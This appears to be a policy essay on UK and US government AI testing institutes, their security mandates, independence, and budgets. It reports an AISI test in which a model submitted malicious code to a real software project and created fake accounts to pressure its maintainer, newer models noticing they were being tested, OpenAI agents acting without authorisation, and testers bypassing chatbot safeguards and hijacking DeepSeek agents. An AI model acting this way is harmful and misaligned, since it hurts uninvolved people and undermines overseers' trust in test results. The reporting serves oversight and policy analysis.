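An evaluator with a security mandate looks mainly for abilities that could cause a disaster, but a model without such abilities can still harm many people one at a time. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds gave an example in the House of Commons on 20 May 2026, when she said that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should now review its voluntary approach to testing.

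Narayan answered that existing law "made a number of those instances illegal" and that the government would enforce it robustly, according to Westminster Brief. He said talks about further policy were continuing. Earlier in the session he mentioned new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which let ministers extend rules on illegal content to chatbots that those rules do not yet cover.

His answer is partly reasonable, because AISI does not have to deal with every harm if another public body does. But "a number of" implies that some of the images were legal. And the police can act only after someone has made an image, whereas an evaluator could find out before release how easily a model will undress a person in a photograph. The developer could then fix the fault before anyone was harmed.

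AISI's mandate may not have been to blame. Kyle had included child sexual abuse in it, so it clearly covered tests for sexualised images of children, and less clearly tests for images of adults. Dodds was also complaining that testing is voluntary, which is a separate problem. AISI cannot forbid a release, so even a mandate covering every kind of sexualised image would have left the decision to xAI. The mandate can't be blamed without knowing whether AISI tested Grok for this fault and what it told the company.

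### The case that security enlarges the field

Supporters of security funding can argue that it pays for research on questions that civil funders had neglected. Their best example is biological misuse. Testing whether a chatbot could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus requires microbiologists, secure premises and permission to handle information that should not be published. A university department gains little from research it cannot publish, and a consumer regulator has no obvious reason to commission it. NSF's main programme on safe AI systems had also excluded work on adversaries.

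This argument is plausible, but it is easy to exaggerate how much civil funders neglected biological threats. NIAID and the EU AI Office, both civil bodies, have funded work on them. The neglected topic was probably how AI changes the danger, which had little urgency before models became capable enough to help create such threats.

Research on loss of control may also have gained from security officials' attention. In October 2026 British ministers said they would consider covering loss of control in the rules that protect hospitals and utilities from cyberattack. They also began preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents and promised to look at how companies could report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). If companies had to report near misses, alignment researchers would learn about failures they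 now have to imagine or stage in a laboratory.

Security funding can add new research questions and crowd out old ones at the same time, as the dispute over biodefence showed. The effect depends largely on whether the money is new. AISI's extra £120 million can pay for more research on misuse without ending other work. The Turing's core grant rises by only £1 million a year until 2029, so its managers will have to fund most new defence projects with outside money or by cutting existing work.

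## Do security priorities make government evaluation less independent?

An evaluator may be free to study a danger but unable to publish what it finds. CAISI seems to have been in that position since June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told it to stop releasing its assessments of AI models. Its staff kept testing, so the change would not appear in a list of its research topics.

Evaluation independence is an evaluator's freedom to choose tests, reach findings and publish them without control by the developer, by political leaders or by the agencies that use the results. Four questions help to measure it:

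- Who chooses the tests?
- Who controls access to the model?
- Who appoints and removes the evaluator's leaders?
- Who decides what the evaluator publishes?

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's computers. Officials who choose the tests can leave hospitals out. A developer that controls access can limit evaluators to a version that refuses to help with hacking. A president who can dismiss the evaluators' director can influence results without interfering directly, because the staff can guess which results would be unwelcome. Officials who control publication can allow every test and withhold the results.

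### CAISI and the White House in 2026

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, Transformer reported. Some unnamed officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. His past work for a company whose models CAISI tests could have created a conflict of interest, but officials presumably knew about it when they chose him.

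In May the Commerce Department removed from its website an announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no reason. Only unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times article attributed the removal to the White House. They said officials wanted the announcement withdrawn while Trump's staff completed an executive order on AI.

Trump signed that order on 2 June. In it, he asked developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The following week, unnamed sources told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross,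 but her quoted remarks did not address the claim.

The halt is well established. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported it as fact on 8 November and added that Congress had begun asking about it in August. It is less certain who gave the instruction.

The order also changed who designs the government's tests. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff, now share responsibility for a classified testing process, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CAISI is not included, although some officials reportedly complained that it was already doing this work.

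On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these tests. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures or the date when companies would start using it. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government produced 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out.

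Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked in October how far the industry had influenced the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later declined to release key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy. The evidence of secrecy is strong because it comes from the administration's own refusals.

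Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them to score well without making it safer. But publishing a list of participating companies or a statement of the legal basis would not help a developer cheat.

On 12 October CNA relayed a news website's report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI six months earlier. If so, the White House gained its influence with the department's consent and before the June halt.

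AP added in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, whose names it withheld to protect current staff. Their account fits the October report but may not be a second confirmation, since the same people may have spoken to both outlets. AP also reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

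CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of a named model since the halt. The nearest thing is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI, CAISI's partner since 2025, developed it with CAISI and tested about 30 models on it. The models often answered questions even when they had recognised the possible harm. Because Scale published the results, in October, they are weak evidence of whether CAISI may publish its own. In July, NIST also announced a separate platform for grading models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which suggests that the halt did not cover all of NIST's AI evaluation.

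Security priorities explain some of these events better than others. The June halt and the secret framework came from officials who wanted security to count for more in model testing. Burns's removal looks more like the result of a political quarrel. The critics AP cited had a different fear, that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. However, OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers, possibly because it preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could delay its products.

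### Can a government fairly test a rival's models?

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models were among its main publications before the halt. In America's AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish its findings. Political leaders had therefore chosen the subject and had an interest in the results.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model and cost 35 per cent less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

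The largest differences were in security. In one test, the models worked as agents carrying out tasks for a user, while attackers tried to divert them with malicious instructions. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey the attackers as the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards in another test, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

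CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 did so at a rate of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. That is roughly twice the American rate in English and at least four times in Chinese. In its summary, CAISI said only that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such claims, which makes the problem sound larger for English-speaking users than it was.

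Lutnick presented the results as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the dispute, called the evaluation a political attack. Hartford pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden spying code, and that a company running DeepSeek's model on its own computers sends no data to China. This is a good answer to Lutnick's broad warning but not to the hijacking results, because running a model on a company's own computers does not make it better at resisting malicious instructions.

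CAISI compared DeepSeek with four American models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, so Hartford was wrong to say that the comparison included no other open model. But one is too few to establish whether weak safeguards are specific to Chinese models or common among models that anyone can download. Hartford also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. This is the more serious complaint about neutrality, because someone has to decide which political claims are misleading before anyone can count them. A Chinese agency could write an equally precise test of how often ChatGPT repeats Washington's claims about Taiwan, and American officials would reject its list of misleading claims.

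CAISI took more visible precautions in its next major DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May. It committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The table shows the percentage of tasks that V4 and the best American model in the comparison each solved.

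| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME | Mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT | Mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3 |
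| PUMaC | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |

To combine such results, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 12 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

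CAISI estimated from these scores that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that the first three benchmarks in the table produced most of the gap. CAISI had run only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest, and PortBench is a private test that outsiders can't repeat. CAISI also gave each subject equal weight, however many benchmarks it contained, so those three carry half of the total weight among the nine in the table. That weighting may be justified, since hacking and programming matter more to most users than competition mathematics, but CAISI's choice affected the estimate.

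Other researchers have found similar gaps. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group. The dispute is mainly about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart shows the American lead increasing, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the lead has stayed roughly constant.

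CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that did not suit a government promoting American AI. CAISI's staff can evidently measure a rival's product fairly well when others can check the method and the answer. They are less able to be neutral about political content, because the government that wrote the test also has a position in the dispute. If the public sees detailed reports on the faults of Chinese models but few on those of American models, it may get a distorted impression even when every number is right.

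### AISI's freedom to publish

AISI has continued to publish, including about its own mistakes. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access enabled and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

AISI published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it frequently called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real use.

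The report is good evidence that AISI can publish findings embarrassing to both a developer and itself. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer objected, because Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI was also investigating its own test, so outside investigators could have better judged whether its staff should have left the internet connection on.

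AISI depends on developers for access because no law requires them to submit models. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, some of which also help to fund its Alignment Project. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) divides accountability into three conditions: an overseer can see what happened, demand reasons and impose consequences. AISI can often see what happened and can ask for reasons, but it can't impose consequences. Still, according to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

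AISI's links to political leaders and intelligence agencies are closer than CAISI's were before 2026. Ministers dropped bias from AISI's mandate in 2025, and it is now in the Cabinet Office. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her earlier dual role probably helped AISI's findings reach the prime minister quickly, but it also meant that she advised on policies those findings might call into question.

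None of this shows that intelligence officials have altered or blocked an AISI report. But AISI's freedom to publish depends largely on custom, because Parliament has not set out the institute's powers in law. Ministers would not need to ask Parliament before giving AISI the kind of instruction that CAISI reportedly received.

### The random-number standard

A civilian body can lose independence even if no one dismisses its leaders or stops its reports, as NIST had already learned. In 2006, NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

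The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. The generator keeps a secret number s. It publishes most of the digits of sQ as its random output and uses sP to set its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can work out sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. Finding d is practically impossible for anyone else.

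Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing the secret number d, and NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST then advised people to stop using the method, and in 2014 removed it from the draft of a revised standard. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d, but a senior NSA official later said it was regrettable that the agency had continued to support the method after 2007.

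NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. The panel of experts reported in 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's knowledge. The panel recommended that NIST keep consulting the agency, as the law required, but hire enough cryptographers of its own to judge the advice and reject it when necessary. NIST later adopted a more open process for developing such standards.

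Judged by the four questions, NIST had looked independent throughout. It had its own director, published its standards and invited comments on them. But it could not, or did not, check what a more expert agency told it. CAISI has a similar problem when it needs a weapons scientist to say whether a model's answer is dangerous.

A weapons scientist has no obvious reason to mislead CAISI, whereas the NSA could gain from weak encryption. Cyber testing is a closer parallel to the encryption case, because the NSA helps set the new classified tests and also breaks into foreign computers. If those tests showed that a model was good at finding software flaws, the agency might want to use that ability for a while before anyone announced it.

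### The Pentagon's weapons testers

In 1983 Congress created an independent evaluator within the Defense Department, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because the military services had a reason to test new weapons under easy conditions. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director approves test plans for major weapons, has a legal right to the department's records, and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. For four decades the office has told Congress about faults in expensive weapons, including aircraft and ships that the services wanted to keep buying.

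In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said a review had found that the office did redundant work the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Critics feared that a smaller staff would miss more faults, particularly as the military was buying more weapons that use AI.

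Hegseth did not change the office's legal powers. It could still report to Congress, but it had half as many people to watch the tests and write the reports. Staff numbers alone don't show how much the cut reduced oversight, and Hegseth may have been right that some of the work was unnecessary. Comparing how many weapons the office reviewed and how many faults it found before and after the cut would give better evidence.

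### What security bodies offer in return

The argument for a larger security role is serious because some tests require secret knowledge, and security agencies usually have more money than a standards body and other officials listen to them. AP reported a version of this argument from people who thought moving CAISI closer to Trump might bring it more prominence and funding.

The strongest argument for security priorities is that they could give evaluators more authority. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the models only days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. An evaluator can be independent and still achieve nothing if nobody consults it. There is less evidence that security priorities bring more money, since Congress had not increased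 CAISI's appropriation by early December.

Secret knowledge is a good reason to withhold dangerous details, but not every finding. In late 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, published its conclusions from a test of four popular chatbots but left out the prompts, the recipes and the names of the models that gave each answer. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO staff posed as ordinary users and asked the chatbots for help with terrorist attacks, without telling the developers. All four resisted at some point, but the testers got round the safeguards each time, and outside experts confirmed that the plans would work.

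The table applies the four questions to the American and British bodies as they stood in late 2026.

| Body | Who chooses the tests? | Who controls access? | Who controls its leadership? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Its own staff, but three other agencies for the new classified process | Developers, by agreement | The Commerce Department on paper, the White House increasingly in practice | White House officials, reportedly |
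| AISI | Its own staff, within ministers' mandate | Developers, voluntarily | The government | AISI, by custom |
| Pentagon testing office | The director approves the services' plans | The director, by legal right | The president, with Senate confirmation | Congress requires yearly reports |
| GAO | Its own staff, here at a senator's request | Nobody special, since it used public versions | The president appoints for 15 years; removal needs Congress | The GAO |

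All four work on threats to national security, and the two with the strongest right to report have that right in law. An evaluator can therefore serve a security purpose and remain independent. Its independence is at greater risk when it has a security purpose but no legal protection, because officials can then cite secrecy whenever a result is inconvenient. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told AP that treating model safety as a security matter also makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights less of a priority.

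However, the GAO tested models that millions of people could already use. CAISI and AISI try to find dangers before release, and for that they need the developers' co-operation or a law that compels it.

### Proposals to protect independence

The simplest proposal is to write CAISI's duties into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would. Transformer argued that this would help protect CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. To prevent a repeat of 2026, Congress would also have to limit the reasons for dismissing the director, or require CAISI to publish its findings unless it could justify keeping a particular detail secret.

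Lawmakers have also discussed which department should house CAISI. The Energy Department has national-security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, and the Defense Department in how armies might use AI. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote growth, but NIST has long published its work. Moving CAISI to Energy or Defense would give it easier access to secret information but probably also more reasons for secrecy. Making it a separate agency inside Commerce, which the AI Security and Innovation Act would have officials study, would remove it from NIST but leave it under the commerce secretary. None of these moves would settle who decides whether CAISI's work is published.

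Others think the present arrangement needs money more than reform. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argued soon after the June halt that CAISI had the right focus but too little capacity. More staff would let CAISI rely less on other agencies' experts, which was the main lesson of the random-number affair. But those staff could not publish anything the White House forbade.

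A more ambitious plan would have private auditors do much of the testing. Developers already hire outside evaluators, but they can limit what those evaluators see and stop using them, as AP noted. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Companies that joined would pay fees into the system. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing a company's business if they found serious faults in its model, because the company would not choose its auditor.

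Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a government tester partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, will make neutral oversight by federal agencies much harder. But the clearinghouse would also be under federal oversight. A president who wanted to protect a favoured company could pressure the officials who accredit the auditors, though that would be harder to hide than an instruction to one small office.

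The plan is also voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Private auditors could not easily test for nuclear or biological weapons knowledge without access to government secrets. For those subjects, the clearinghouse would still need a body like CAISI, and Congress would still have to decide who controls that body's reports.

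## How far can these comparisons be trusted?

In 2026 Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI, and in November AP reported that AISI's budget was about eight times CAISI's. Neither outlet explained how it calculated its ratio. Both ratios are defensible, and they probably differ because the outlets counted the money differently.

### Six times or eight times?

The calculation needs a yearly budget for each institute and an exchange rate. AISI's money comes from a £240 million settlement in the UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years, up to 2028–29, and their capital budgets for four, up to 2029–30, but did not say which period applied to AISI. The settlement is worth £80 million a year if it covers three years and £60 million a year if it covers four.

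The £240 million covers four years, according to DSIT's later figures. Civil Service World's article could suggest three, because it mentioned the sum while discussing digital funding for "the next three years". The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, which matches DSIT's figure for 2025–26.

The exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million into $161 million. CAISI had $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million counting half of its two-year loan.

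| AISI's yearly budget | In dollars | Ratio if CAISI has $10 million | Ratio if CAISI has $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million | $80 million | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| £66 million | $88 million | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £80 million | $107 million | 10.7 | 7.1 |

AP's ratio of eight fits £60 million and $10 million, and Transformer's fits £66 million and $15 million, but either outlet may have used other figures. For example, dividing the mistaken £80 million by $10 million without converting pounds to dollars also gives eight.

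The exchange rate matters least. At any rate between $1.25 and $1.40 to the pound, AP's ratio would stay between 7.5 and 8.4, whereas including the loan cuts it by a third. The loan should be counted when measuring how much CAISI could spend, but not how much Congress chose to give it. Neither ratio includes the extra £120 million that ministers promised AISI in October 2026. Spread over three years, that money would raise AISI's budget to about 13 times CAISI's appropriation.

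The two budgets also cover different things. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, a much smaller gap than the one in funding. AISI lists more than £15 million in grants separately from its £66 million, so it is unclear whether the yearly figure includes them. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which is outside its budget. CAISI borrows scientists whose salaries other agencies pay. AISI is clearly better funded, but the ratio of their budgets is a poor measure of how much more testing it can do.

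### How much of Britain's package is for security?

The government did not publish a single total for the AI measures in the October 2026 Budget. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totals the sums announced before the Budget at £621 million, of which £415 million was for AISI, biosecurity and cyber defence. The items that techUK listed afterwards come to about £701 million. The larger total probably reflects the final package better, since Professional Security reported £140 million for the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which matches techUK's investment and procurement figures combined.

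| What counts | £ million | Share of £621 million | Share of £701 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, biosecurity and cyber defence | 415 | 67% | 59% |
| AISI and biosecurity | 285 | 46% | 41% |
| AISI and cyber defence | 250 | 40% | 36% |
| AISI alone | 120 | 19% | 17% |

A minister could truthfully say that two-thirds of the announced money was for security, and a critic that less than a fifth was for AI safety research. The answer changes by more than 40 percentage points depending on what is counted, but by at most 8 depending on which total is used.

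Most of the biosecurity and cyber money falls outside AI safety research if we count only work that would lose its purpose if AI posed no danger. Most of AISI's tests of AI models would count, but vaccines and software repairs would not, because diseases and hackers existed before AI. A broader definition could include everything, since AI safety research covers preventing harm from misuse, and detecting a virus early reduces the harm if AI helps more people to make a dangerous one, but by the same reasoning a hospital's intensive-care beds would count too.

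However, AISI's £120 million may be too low. Some of the £80 million for procurement will pay for AI assurance, and counting all of it would raise the share of the £701 million from 17 to 29 per cent. The National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go rogue, is also closer to safety research than a vaccine is, but its £40 million is not in either total.

Professional Security also reported £154 million for cyber defences. With the new unit counted, security's share of the enlarged package is about 63 per cent if the £154 million includes the £130 million for the two listed cyber projects, and 68 per cent if it is separate money.

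All these percentages describe one set of announcements and leave out what the government was already spending. The October package was mostly for security, but British public research as a whole was not. According to techUK's *The Industrial Strategy* (2026), the government plans to invest £86 billion in research and development from 2026–27 to 2029–30, and AISI's £240 million for the same years is about 0.3 per cent of that.

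### What the totals leave out

Outsiders cannot see how much the intelligence agencies spend on testing AI. The Treasury planned to raise the British agencies' budget by £600 million in real terms over the spending review period, without saying how much would go to AI. If 5 per cent of the increase went to AI testing, that would be £30 million, half of AISI's yearly budget.

Cyber defence also complicates comparisons between countries. The US military requested about $15.1 billion for its cyber activities in fiscal 2026, including $9.1 billion for cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. If Britain's National Cyber Shield counts as AI safety spending, so should the comparable part of that $9.1 billion. Since $9.1 billion is about 900 times CAISI's appropriation, even a small part of it would probably put the United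 States ahead.

American figures can also include money that Congress has never provided. A draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, and the administration has requested $27 million, but Congress had appropriated neither sum by early December 2026. If the comparison used the $100 million, AISI, with £60 million, would appear slightly smaller than CAISI instead of eight times as large. If it used the $27 million, AISI would appear three times as large.

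British announcements often cover several years, and the periods differ or are missing. In the October package, the AI Economics Institute's money covers three years and AISI's has no stated period, so adding the two gives a total but not a yearly rate. The budgeted sum may also differ from the announced one. A budget document published by the UK Parliament shows that £42 million announced for an AI programme became £40.5 million after an adjustment under the formula for funding Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Officials had also renamed the programme from AI Exemplars to AI Frontiers, so a search for the old name could miss it.

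Departments' spending totals change when staff move between them. DSIT took over the Government Cyber Directorate from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, and AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office a year later. A table of security spending by department would show both moves as changes in spending, even if neither body's budget had changed.

Free help from companies is even harder to value. The "£300m" in Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* is £100 million of public money plus up to £200 million of credits, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting this help at full value would raise security's share of techUK's total from 59 to 68 per cent, even though public spending would stay the same.

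AISI's testing depends on early access to new models, which has no listed price. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). AISI could do less with the same budget until it regained access. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister said that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

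### New names for the same work

Some of the apparent shift to security is a change of name. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a report on two years of tests, covering cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and human influence. AISI got its new name partway through those two years, so at least some of this work began before the change. The announcement of the new name, reposted in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, presents the new criminal misuse team as the "next stage" of existing work. Two people told Transformer that CAISI was also still doing the model testing and research it had begun under Biden.

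Other name changes come with some new work. Britain's renamed partnership with Canada, described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), still covers evaluation methods and links the same two institutes, but the governments added the use of intelligence channels for sensitive reports.

Work can also change while the name stays the same. CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026, months before it was renamed again. Its latest full name contains "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, so a document search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it.

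### What else changed at the same time

Even perfect accounts would not show why governments changed their priorities. Four other changes happened over the same period, and each could explain part of the apparent effect of a security agenda.

Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Trump returned to office in January 2025. Each country renamed its institute within eight months of the change. techUK's *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update* (2026) noted that the October 2026 Budget was the first under Andy Burnham and John Healey. New ministers often want programmes of their own, so changes of government may have sped up the shift towards national security, but the shift began earlier. Rishi Sunak's government had already put the director of GCHQ on its AI taskforce's board, and Biden's officials had set up a taskforce on national-security testing.

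AI models also became more capable. In April 2026, security minister Dan Jarvis told a conference that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, some of which experts had missed for over two decades (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). Mythos may help explain the cyber money in the October package. It cannot explain AISI's renaming, which came 14 months before the speech, although Kyle had seen AISI's results on less capable models by then.

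Serious cyber incidents also increased. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before. Most were attacks by hostile states. During 2026, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, one of which had hacked an Australian government website. The flaws in the PHP programming language came in October.

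More capable models and serious incidents can lead a government to prioritise security, so both they and that priority can help explain the same spending. Suppose Mythos frightened ministers, who then decided to put security first and paid for the cyber shield. Mythos would have caused the new priority, which in turn led to the spending. However, it would be misleading to attribute spending to that priority if almost any government would have approved it after such a shock.

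General cuts to science could also shrink civil AI research, even if nobody cared about security. This matters mainly in the United States, where the administration has twice tried to cut NSF's budget by more than half. If NSF made fewer grants for work on bias in AI, researchers would need to check whether grants in unrelated fields, such as astronomy, had fallen just as much.

In Britain, a general shortage of science money does not explain why Kyle told AISI not to focus on bias. The Treasury's 2025 plans had DSIT's budget growing by an average of 2.8 per cent a year in real terms from 2023–24 to 2028–29, though by only 0.9 per cent a year from 2025–26 onwards.

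### Why two countries cannot settle the cause

Britain and the United States both gave their institutes security mandates. Britain's AISI published the first public overview of its findings ten months after its renaming, and ministers later promised it much more money. The American institute, CAISI, saw its appropriation stay at $10 million, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model assessments, though it kept testing. A security mandate therefore does not always bring secrecy or a larger budget.

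The timing of events in the United States supports the same conclusion about secrecy. CAISI became a security-focused centre in June 2025 and published two major evaluations of DeepSeek's models over the following year. The halt came only in June 2026, so the security mandate alone did not cause it, though it may have made the halt easier to justify.

The difference in money may come from how each country approves spending and have little to do with how much each government valued its institute. The Trump administration asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget to about two and a half times its size, a bigger proportional increase than AISI will get if its new money covers three years. But CAISI's increase was stuck in a dispute over defence and other spending, whereas a British chancellor with a majority in Parliament can usually get a Budget passed.

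Several differences could explain the contrast in publication between CAISI and AISI, and a comparison of only two countries cannot hold the others constant while one changes. The White House was directly involved in CAISI's affairs. The main developers are American, so CAISI's findings could embarrass companies that Trump's officials wanted to promote or, in Anthropic's case, had quarrelled with. AISI may also have had stronger habits of publishing, or ministers who saw its reports as a source of British influence.

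The two cases also affect each other. Trump's request that companies delay British access to their models changed what AISI could test. The institutes share research and test many of the same models, so similar results in London and Washington may have a single source. Comparing two countries because both turned to security also leaves out governments that responded differently to the same models. The EU AI Office, for example, pays for tests for both weapons risks and social harms.

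### Where the historical cases stop fitting

Companies now pay for most research on the most advanced AI models. Nobody had a comparable role in Cold War physics, biodefence or foreign aid, which limits how much the history of those fields applies to AI.

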